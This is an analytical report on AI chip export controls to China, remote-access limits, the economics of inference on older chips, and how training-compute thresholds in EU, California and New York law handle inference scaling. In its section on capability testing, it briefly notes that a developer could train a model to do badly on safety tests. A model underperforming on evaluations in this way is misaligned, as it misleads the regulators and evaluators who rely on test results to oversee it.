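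These figures are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI uses a price range of $22,000 to $35,000 per chip for the H100 and H200. At those prices, $2.4 billion would buy 70,000 to 110,000 chips, and the 600,000 in Hong Kong would be worth at least $13 billion. Either NVIDIA had not yet recorded most of the Hong Kong chips as sales, or the count is too high.

At the start of December 2026, US rules still allowed H200 exports case by case, but NVIDIA had stopped shipping them and China was restricting imports.

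### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use chips in other countries over the internet. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the customer, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. That changed on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Data centres that already provide more than this have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

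The limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s. In 100 days at 40% of peak speed, these could complete a training run of 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half a per cent of the estimated training compute for Grok 4. Based on the earlier estimate for a 70-billion-parameter model, the same chips could generate answers for about 4,100 users at once. The limit therefore rules out frontier training but allows a modest inference service.

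The limit also favours older chips, because it counts only arithmetic performance, not memory bandwidth. A company could rent about 2,400 A100s without exceeding it, and these would have nearly twice the memory bandwidth of 758 H100s. The H20 doesn't appear to count at all, since IFP places it in an export category that the new rule doesn't list.

BIS adds up the capacity of data centres that share computing resources or workloads. It would clearly combine the capacity of sites used for the same training run. A company that rented separate copies of a finished model at unconnected sites might stay below the limit at each, although BIS could decide that the sites share a workload.

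### The case for tighter limits

Those who want tighter limits argue that inference is no longer just a step after training. IFP points out that developers use it to generate training data and to run reinforcement learning, and that reasoning models give better answers when they use more inference. In *Ban the H20*, an essay for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Somala adds that AI agents and automated researchers need inference chips for long periods. If they are right, restricting only the chips that suit training would leave a growing part of AI development unrestricted.

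Somala also argues for imposing bans early, because chips stay useful for inference for years after they stop being competitive for training. A late ban therefore leaves a large stock in service. This argument fits the evidence on service life well.

IFP warned that the 2025 order of 1.3 million H20s was more than six times the size of Colossus, xAI's cluster and then the world's largest, based on the number of chips. By operation rate, the order equalled about 195,000 H100s, or roughly one Colossus, but by memory bandwidth it equalled about 1.55 million H100s. So the order would have added far more to China's capacity for decode than to its capacity for training.

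Somala also suggests, less convincingly, that efficient models could more than make up for having a fifteenth of the hardware. DeepSeek's R1 cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, but DeepSeek released it as an open-weight model, so American companies can run it just as efficiently.

Opponents of H200 sales emphasise quantity. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could otherwise produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. Deliveries have been far smaller. IFP estimates that the US would acquire 21 to 49 times as much new AI compute as China in 2026 without exports or smuggling, but only 1.2 to 6.7 times as much with unrestricted H200 sales.

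IFP also estimates that inference costs one to five times as much on H200s as on Blackwell chips, depending on the workload. SemiAnalysis's later benchmarks show larger gaps between H100s and Blackwell racks on DeepSeek R1, so H200s may be less competitive on the largest models than IFP estimated.

### Is the H20 20% faster than the H100?

The most widely used claim in the H20 debate is that the chip is 20% faster than the H100 at inference. IFP states it without conditions. It comes from Patel and colleagues, who wrote in November 2023 that the H20 was "over 20% faster" at running language models. NVIDIA had only samples at that point, and mass production was about a month away.

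Somala reports that at low batch sizes, the H20 produces 20% more tokens per second, almost exactly what its 19% higher memory bandwidth would lead us to expect. Somala also says the H20 takes 25% less time per token, which would make it 33% faster. Its extra bandwidth can't explain a gain that large, so the two figures probably come from different tests.

The 20% figure therefore holds for decode with few simultaneous users. In the earlier calculations, the H100 overtakes the H20 at about 44 simultaneous requests with short texts, and even with long texts the H20 is no faster than the H100 at 60. A large commercial service normally uses big batches to reduce costs, so 20% is a poor estimate of what a million H20s add to such a service.

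### Arguments against tighter limits

The H20's slow arithmetic does restrict inference. The chip performs 8-bit operations at 15% of the H100's rate, so it falls behind in prefill and large batches, which makes it weakest at long documents and agent tasks. Better software can also make the H20 less competitive. Somala notes that DeepSeek's compression method shrinks the KV cache by more than 90%, which leaves arithmetic as the limit for more kinds of work.

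NVIDIA's main argument is commercial. Jensen Huang, who led the company at the time, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?*. Huang also told Trump that exports were necessary for US leadership in AI. Kessler defended the H200 decision similarly, saying controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

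IFP and McGuire reply that China can't make enough AI chips to meet its own demand, so imports add to its total instead of replacing domestic chips. IFP also expects Beijing to protect Chinese chipmakers whatever the US does. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports in 2026 support that prediction, since Chinese companies needed more computing power. They fit less well with McGuire's view that Beijing refused the H20 as a tactic to obtain better chips, because the H200 was a better chip and the US had already approved it.

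Whether the H20 was a loophole depends partly on the purpose of the controls. If they were meant to stop frontier training, as CSET's account of the 2023 limits suggests, it arguably was not one. McGuire, however, describes the goal as hindering China's ability to develop or run AI models at scale, and the January 2026 rule explicitly mentions inference when it requires buyers to control who uses the chips remotely. The stronger reason to consider the H20 a loophole is that reinforcement learning generates much of its training material by inference, so a limit that ignores inference no longer covers all of training.

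### What Chinese developers use for inference

Chinese companies run models on a mix of domestic chips, H20s and older NVIDIA chips. They stockpiled A100s, A800s and H800s in 2022 and 2023, and Somala says many firms later gave up developing their own models and left chips underused. These chips are often spread across small clusters that are poorly suited to training but can each run copies of a finished model.

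The table compares Huawei's chips with NVIDIA's. The Huawei figures come from the Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025).

| Chip | 16-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth | Links between chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 376 | 1.6 TB/s | 392 GB/s |
| Ascend 910C | 752 | 3.2 TB/s | 540 GB/s |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
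| H100 | 989 | 3.35 TB/s | 900 GB/s |
| B200 | 2,250 | 8.0 TB/s | 1,800 GB/s |

The 910B has more than twice the H20's TPP, but SemiAnalysis found the H20 faster in practice because of its memory, according to TechPowerUp. Huawei reportedly made about 200,000 910Bs in 2024. Together, the million H20s sold that year had only about twice the operation rate of those 910Bs but more than 12 times the memory bandwidth. Comparing operation rates alone would greatly understate how much China's inference capacity depended on NVIDIA, even without counting the tens of thousands of better chips that smugglers probably brought in.

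The 910C's specifications are much closer to the H100's, with 76% of its operation rate and 96% of its memory bandwidth. DeepSeek found that the 910C reached about 60% of the H100's inference performance. Part of the shortfall is probably due to software, since Blablová and Rahman report that developers find Huawei's programming tools unstable and poorly documented.

ByteDance and Tencent have said they plan to use Huawei chips for inference and keep their NVIDIA chips for training. This makes sense because a faulty chip disrupts inference much less than training. Huawei has also made inference its main target in China.

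Memory may limit this strategy more than processor design does. In December 2024, the US restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold on its own. McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could obtain up to 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but only enough HBM to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. Even at two dies per chip, as in the 910C, well over half of the dies would go unused. Plans for the restriction leaked nearly six months early, which let Huawei stockpile a year's supply of HBM. Without the leak, the restriction might have had an effect sooner.

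The HBM restriction doesn't cover memory already attached to a processor, so NVIDIA could sell H20s without a licence while Huawei could not buy the same kind of memory separately. IFP proposes two ways to close this gap. The first is for BIS to restrict data-centre chips that come with controlled HBM. This would be simple because the definitions already exist, but chipmakers could avoid it by using ordinary graphics memory, which reaches 1.8 TB per second on an RTX 5090, nearly as fast as the memory on an A100. The second is for BIS to add memory bandwidth as a third general test, alongside TPP and performance density. This would cover every type of memory, and BIS could adjust the limit as chips improve.

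## Do training-compute thresholds still identify the systems that matter?

Export limits apply to chips, but several AI laws apply to models whose training compute exceeds a threshold. Training compute is fixed once training ends, so running a model on old chips can't move it across a threshold. Old chips can still make thresholds less reliable for identifying capable models, because they supply extra inference, which often makes a finished model more capable. They add little for a company with millions of users, but one old server can supply a lot of extra inference for someone who needs answers to only a few hard questions.

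### Thresholds in law and in proposals

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk. In either case, the developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, above which the Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose. A chess program trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would not count as general-purpose, because it can only play chess.

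California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it releases a model above that threshold and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. New York has adopted nearly the same rules. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) keeps the 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. It takes effect in January 2027, according to Tam's *United States*.

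The lowest thresholds are in an international agreement proposed by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that studies the risks of advanced AI. The agreement would halt the development of superintelligence. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) describes its three limits, which are included in the table. Post-training is the work that follows a model's initial training on text, such as reinforcement learning.

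| Threshold (FLOP) | Source | Status | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI | proposed | declaration, approval and oversight of the training run |
| 10²³ | EU guidelines | in use | documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data |
| 10²³ of post-training | MIRI | proposed | a ban |
| 10²⁴ | MIRI | proposed | a ban |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | in force | evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity |
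| 10²⁶ | California | in force | transparency and incident reports, plus a safety framework for large companies |
| 10²⁶ | New York | from January 2027 | nearly the same as in California |

xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above all of them. The 70-billion-parameter example model from the first section took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so it is below the systemic-risk line in the EU but above the level at which MIRI would ban training.

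### Operations count the same on any chip

SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations", whatever the hardware. Unlike TPP, the measure in US export rules, this count doesn't depend on how many bits each operation uses. A developer who switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic may finish training in half the time, but the count stays the same. Training on A100s instead of H100s doesn't change the count either, though it takes more chips or more time.

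The table shows how many chips would reach each total in 100 days at 40% of their 16-bit peak.

| Total (FLOP) | H100s | A100s | H20s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² | 3 | 9 | 20 |
| 10²³ | 29 | 93 | 196 |
| 10²⁴ | 290 | 930 | 2,000 |
| 10²⁵ | 2,900 | 9,300 | 20,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 93,000 | 196,000 |

Few owners of old chips could reach the highest compute thresholds. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would need about 9% of all the A100s and A800s sold since 2022. But a single server with eight A100s would pass 10²² FLOP in about four months. Old chips therefore matter much more for enforcing MIRI's limits than California's.

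A developer also has to estimate the total, and the chip can affect that estimate. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the Commission accepts estimates based on either the hardware or the model's architecture. For the example model, the architecture-based estimate is 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the hardware-based estimate, assuming 10,000 H100s running for 18 days at 40% of peak, is about the same. A developer who mistakenly used the H100's sparse rate from the data sheet would get 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and wrongly conclude that the model had exceeded the EU threshold.

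Compute used after training doesn't count toward a training-compute threshold, even if the model eventually uses far more compute answering questions than it took to train. Old chips change how much inference can follow and who can provide it.

### How far can inference replace training compute?

Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, argued in a February 2025 essay for Forethought that extra inference could let models below a threshold perform like models above it. The essay offers a rule of thumb:

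effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Pre-training is the initial training on text. If a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ FLOP uses 10,000 times its normal inference, the rule gives an exponent of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it should perform almost as well as a model pre-trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. California's law would cover only the second model.

The main obstacle Ord saw was that methods of using more inference often stop improving with further compute. Ord still warned in the essay that inference scaling "threatens to break this entire approach" of training-compute thresholds. The milder revised version of October 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, concludes that inference scaling complicates thresholds but is not necessarily a reason to abandon them, since models with a lot of training compute also benefit from extra inference.

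Ord offers evidence that the plateaus are moving: OpenAI's o3 used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini. But these are different models, so the comparison doesn't show that one model can make good use of 10,000 times its normal inference.

*The Inference Gap*, by Caparelli Piochi, cites DeepSeek R1 as a real example. Training R1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a third of the EU's systemic-risk threshold, yet it matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1. A model below the threshold can therefore be very capable, but we can't tell from this case how much of R1's capability came from longer reasoning, because DeepSeek also used reinforcement learning and efficient training methods.

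Ruiloba Portilla tested Ord's argument on a larger set of models. Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, publishes each model's benchmark scores and the number of tokens the model generated. Ruiloba Portilla matched these results with Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, grouped the results by training compute and tokens generated, and averaged the ten best scores in each group. The four benchmarks covered graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond), competition mathematics, very hard questions from many subjects, and reasoning about long texts.

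On GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10²⁴ FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes this as 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, or 25 times as much, to save one order of training compute. But the two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, or about 1.2 orders. On the long-text benchmark, saving one order of training compute took about one order more inference. All these figures fit a 2023 estimate of one to two orders by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI.

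Ord's rule implies the same exchange rate, because 1 ÷ 0.7 is about 1.4. The disagreement is about how many times a model can repeat the trade. Ord's 10²⁴ model needs three successive tenfold savings to perform like a 10²⁷ model.

Ruiloba Portilla's data suggest that, for now, models with less training compute are unlikely to catch up with models with more by using more tokens. Scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens for models released in every half-year period, and models with more training compute scored higher at any given number of tokens. On most of the benchmarks, though, newer models kept improving up to larger numbers of tokens than older ones did, so a levelling-off point measured in 2026 may be too low for models released in 2028.

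How well inference compute substitutes for training compute also depends on the task. OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B took nine times as much training compute as gpt-oss 20B. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as many points as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more. The larger model tended to have the advantage on harder benchmarks, so inference is probably a poor substitute for training on the tasks that most worry regulators.

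The exchange rate is uncertain. The figure of 1.4 comes from one score on one benchmark, and most developers of closed models don't disclose their training compute. It compares different models, not versions of one model with more or less training, so some of the difference may come from better data or methods. It also leaves out a common use of inference, in which a model tries a problem many times and a checker picks the best answer. Ruiloba Portilla did the work on a MIRI fellowship, and the result is convenient for MIRI's proposal.

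Counting tokens also overstates how much more inference compute a smaller model needs to make up for less training compute, because each of its tokens takes fewer operations. Under the usual scaling of model size with training compute, a model with a tenth of the training compute has about a third of the parameters, so writing 25 times as many tokens takes about eight times as many operations. The difference in operations per token can be much smaller. The two gpt-oss models use 5.1 billion and 3.6 billion parameters per token, and at that ratio, 25 times as many tokens would take about 18 times as many operations.

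### What old chips can pay for

If it takes 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference compute to make up for one order of magnitude less training compute, then multiplying inference compute by x is equivalent to multiplying training compute by x^(1 ÷ 1.4). The table applies this to the groups of chips discussed earlier, using their shares of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. It assumes that all the extra inference compute is used to improve each answer rather than to answer more questions.

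| Chips added | Inference multiplied by | Equivalent to multiplying training compute by |
|---|---|---|
| A100s and H20s, by operation rate | 1.03 | 1.02 |
| A100s and H20s, by bandwidth | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| All older and lower-grade NVIDIA chips, including Hopper | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| As many chips again as the world has | 2 | 1.6 |
| Enough for a 25-fold increase | 25 | 10 |

A regulator who wanted to offset the A100s and H20s, counted by bandwidth, would lower a 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to about 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This change is smaller than the uncertainty in most estimates of training compute.

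A single company would gain more if it could get a large share of the old chips. If used to run a small model, the A100s and A800s sold since 2022 could have added 47% to 69% to OpenAI's inference compute at the end of 2025, which is equivalent to having 1.3 to 1.5 times as much training compute. Using 25 times as much inference compute for all its users would have required about 22 million H100 equivalents, more than all the AI chips sold by then.

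Growth in the supply of new chips provides that extra compute much faster than old chips do. If the stock grows 2.5- to 3.3-fold a year, it becomes 25 times as large in about three years. Prices fall even faster than the stock grows. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's combined index falls by a median factor of 73 a year, or by a factor of 27 on a different average that leaves out one outlying score level. At those rates, a 25-fold increase in cost would be offset in 9 to 12 months. But much of that decline comes from better models replacing worse ones, so the cost of running any one model falls more slowly.

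The calculation is different for someone with only a few questions. A server with eight A100s can run the 70-billion-parameter example model at about 10 milliseconds per token for one user. At that speed, a 1,000-token answer takes 10 seconds, and an answer with 25 times as much reasoning takes about four minutes.

Even the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's example is affordable on that scale. It comes to 10 million tokens, which the model could produce as 400 attempts of 25,000 tokens each. If the server handles 32 attempts at a time, and the model's cache is like that of Llama 3.1 70B, the job takes about an hour and a half. At Zeoli's estimated A100 rents, it costs less than $20. Whether it gives a much better answer depends on the plateau and on having some way to tell which of the 400 attempts is right. Proofs and computer programs are easier to check than business plans.

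Ord expected the first problem for thresholds to be very large increases in inference on a few important tasks, and hardware does not prevent such increases. Ord also points out that inference is easy to spread across many sites, which makes rules based on monitoring large data centres or checking cloud customers' identities less effective. Old chips increase the number of sites that can run inference, at least for open-weight models.

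### Inference that produces training data

Ord's second argument is about inference that a developer runs before releasing a model. The developer can let a model reason at length, train a new model to give equally good answers without the long reasoning, and then repeat the process with the new model. Ord calls this iterated distillation and amplification.

AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that plays the board game Go, shows that a model can improve by training on the results of its own search. The program played 25,000 games against itself, searching through thousands of possible moves to improve on its first guesses. The network was then trained to predict the moves the search had chosen, and the improved network played the next 25,000 games. After three days, the program won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days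 its rating was 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. The final network still played at a professional level without search.

Most uses of language models lack the clear rules and definite winner that Go has. In October 2025 Ord wrote that no lab appeared to have made the full cycle work for language models, and Ruiloba Portilla found only indirect evidence of it. Models have been shrinking by about half every 15 months relative to the size that would make training most efficient, and inference has become much cheaper. Both trends lower the cost of generating training data, but developers also want small, cheap models to serve customers.

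Developers already routinely use inference to generate synthetic training text and to run reinforcement learning, and old chips can do much of this work. Unlike inference after release, this inference can also count towards a legal threshold.

The EU's rules most clearly count inference compute used to develop a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, notes that the AI Act includes the compute for all activities meant to improve a model before deployment, explicitly including synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. California's SB 53 and New York's law both count the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Generating answers is part of reinforcement learning, so it most naturally counts under both state laws. Neither mentions synthetic data, so text that a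 developer generates before the training run begins may not count.

Counting the compute used to generate answers can raise a model's total substantially. Suppose the developer of the example model adds a round of reinforcement learning in which the training steps take 7.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If generating the answers takes four times as much compute, as Jaghouar and colleagues reported for INTELLECT-2, the model's total rises from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold. Without the generated answers, the total would be 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 500 tokens per second per chip, about 4,900 A100s located far from the training cluster could generate those answers in 100 days.

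Whether a rule counts discarded text makes an even bigger difference. Generating a training set with a model of the same size adds a third to the compute for training on it, because writing a token takes a third as many operations as training on it. But a developer who keeps only the best tenth of the text has to generate ten times as much. For the example model, the total would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the rule counted the compute for generating only the text that was kept, and 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP if it counted the compute for generating all of it.

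Hardware-based estimates are also less reliable for this kind of work. An A100 generating text for 32 users with an 8-bit model runs at about a fifth of its peak operation rate, while an H20 doing the same job uses most of its peak rate. A developer who assumed 40% of peak for both chips would overestimate the A100s' operations by about a factor of two and count less than half of the H20s' operations.

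Many of the small models that suit old chips derive from much larger ones. A distilled model learns to imitate a larger model, and a quantised one stores the same parameters in fewer bits. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the original model's training compute counts towards both under the EU guidelines. Compressing a model until it fits on an old card therefore doesn't take it below the EU threshold. New York originally planned to cover distilled models as well, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the final version of the law dropped this.

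Someone who modifies another developer's model can also become responsible for it. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* puts the EU's threshold for the modification at one third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about what 3,100 A100s could do in 100 days. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few old servers uses far less.

Counting the compute doesn't guarantee that anyone outside the company learns about the model in time. Ord worries that developers could improve their models repeatedly in private, because the EU's duties apply when a model goes on the market. This is mostly right, and Huijts's *Pacing Frontier AI Models* also concludes that the AI Act generally doesn't cover internal research models. But according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a developer may have to notify the Commission before training ends. California's law goes further,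 since its quarterly risk summaries cover models that a large developer uses only internally.

### The case for a simple first filter

Defenders of training-compute thresholds mostly accept that training compute is an imperfect measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose 2024 paper Ord cites, value thresholds because they let regulators examine a few potentially dangerous models and leave the rest alone. The Institute for Law & AI article likewise treats a threshold as a way to select models for closer scrutiny, such as tests of what they can do.

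Training compute is a practical basis for a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training starts and prepare to comply. Outsiders can check it afterwards, for example against a cloud provider's records of how many hours each chip ran. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Training compute is also a count of operations, so it is the same whether a run uses old chips or new ones.

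Ruiloba Portilla's results support this use. If models with more training compute score higher at every level of inference, the most capable systems will still be above the threshold. The threshold is less reliable for catching models just below it that perform like models above it. The article suggests adding a safety buffer by setting the threshold lower than the level that causes concern. The EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP already provides such a buffer relative to California's 10²⁶, because a 10²⁵ model with about 25 times as much inference may perform like a 10²⁶ one.

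Better training methods reduce the training compute every developer needs to reach a given capability, with or without extra inference. The article cites an estimate that these improvements are equivalent to doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, a developer can match a 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP after two and a half years, so a fixed threshold needs regular revision. The Commission can change the EU threshold itself. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year from January 2027, but it can't adopt them.

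A general threshold also misses small models trained for one dangerous field. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a frontier language model. The 2023 US executive order set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of its general threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Some such models need so little compute that they would fall below any practical threshold, and old chips are more than enough to train them.

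### Alternatives

One alternative is to build inference into the threshold. Ord suggests covering every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, plus those above about 10²⁴ that were post-trained to use a lot of inference. This would cover R1-type models whatever hardware they run on, because it depends on how the developer trained the model. But the line would be less clear, and there would be many more models to supervise. By the article's count, more than 200 models were above 10²³ FLOP when the largest had only just passed 10²⁵.

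Caparelli Piochi would instead have developers declare the most reasoning a user can request for one answer, and test for dangerous capabilities at that level. This works when the developer runs the model on its own servers. For open-weight models, the proposal is a statement in the model's documentation, but that can't stop someone with a few A100s from using more inference than the developer tested. A limit on each answer also doesn't cap the total inference an agent uses, since it may call a model hundreds of times for one task.

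Lawmakers have also used company size and spending as thresholds. A revenue test like California's $500 million doesn't depend on which chips a company uses. It identifies companies that can supply inference to millions of people, but not a small group using one server to work on an important question. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act relies more heavily on company size and spending. Its full licensing scheme would apply only above very large revenue and AI-spending thresholds, according to thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

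Tests based on the cost of a training run are also flawed, because that cost depends heavily on the chip and the date. New York's original bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute. At 40% of peak speed, 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $560 million on H100s at summer 2023 rents, and about $120 million at October 2025 rents. It would cost about $52 million on GB200s, at SemiAnalysis' estimate of what they cost a large cloud company, and $230 million to $350 million on A100s, at Zeoli's rents. The cost test would therefore have covered a model trained on old chips and exempted an identical one trained efficiently on new chips.

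Limits on clusters of chips, such as the new US rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies, work reasonably well against large training runs. They are much less effective against inference, because a single server with eight A100s can run a capable model. A limit low enough to cover such a server would affect a huge number of ordinary businesses. The A100s and A800s sold since 2022 would fill about 127,000 of these servers, and each server could cross MIRI's lowest threshold within months. MIRI's agreement would therefore require far more detailed knowledge of who owns old chips than any current law does.

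Testing capabilities directly comes closest to measuring what regulators care about, and the results don't depend on the age of the chip. The EU can already use test results to designate a model below its compute threshold. According to Ord, California couldn't switch to a test-based system under SB 53. The Institute for Law & AI article lists several problems with relying on tests alone: there is no standard method, outsiders find the results hard to verify, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests. Tests also come after training, when the developer has spent the money and the risk may already exist.

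Extra inference also complicates safety testing, because a test with a short reasoning limit can make a model look safer than it is. Evaluators can reduce this problem by raising the limit until the score stops improving. For an open-weight model, they should also assume that users will make many attempts and keep the best one. That can make testing 25 times as expensive or more, but evaluators could run much of it on old chips because they don't need the results within seconds.
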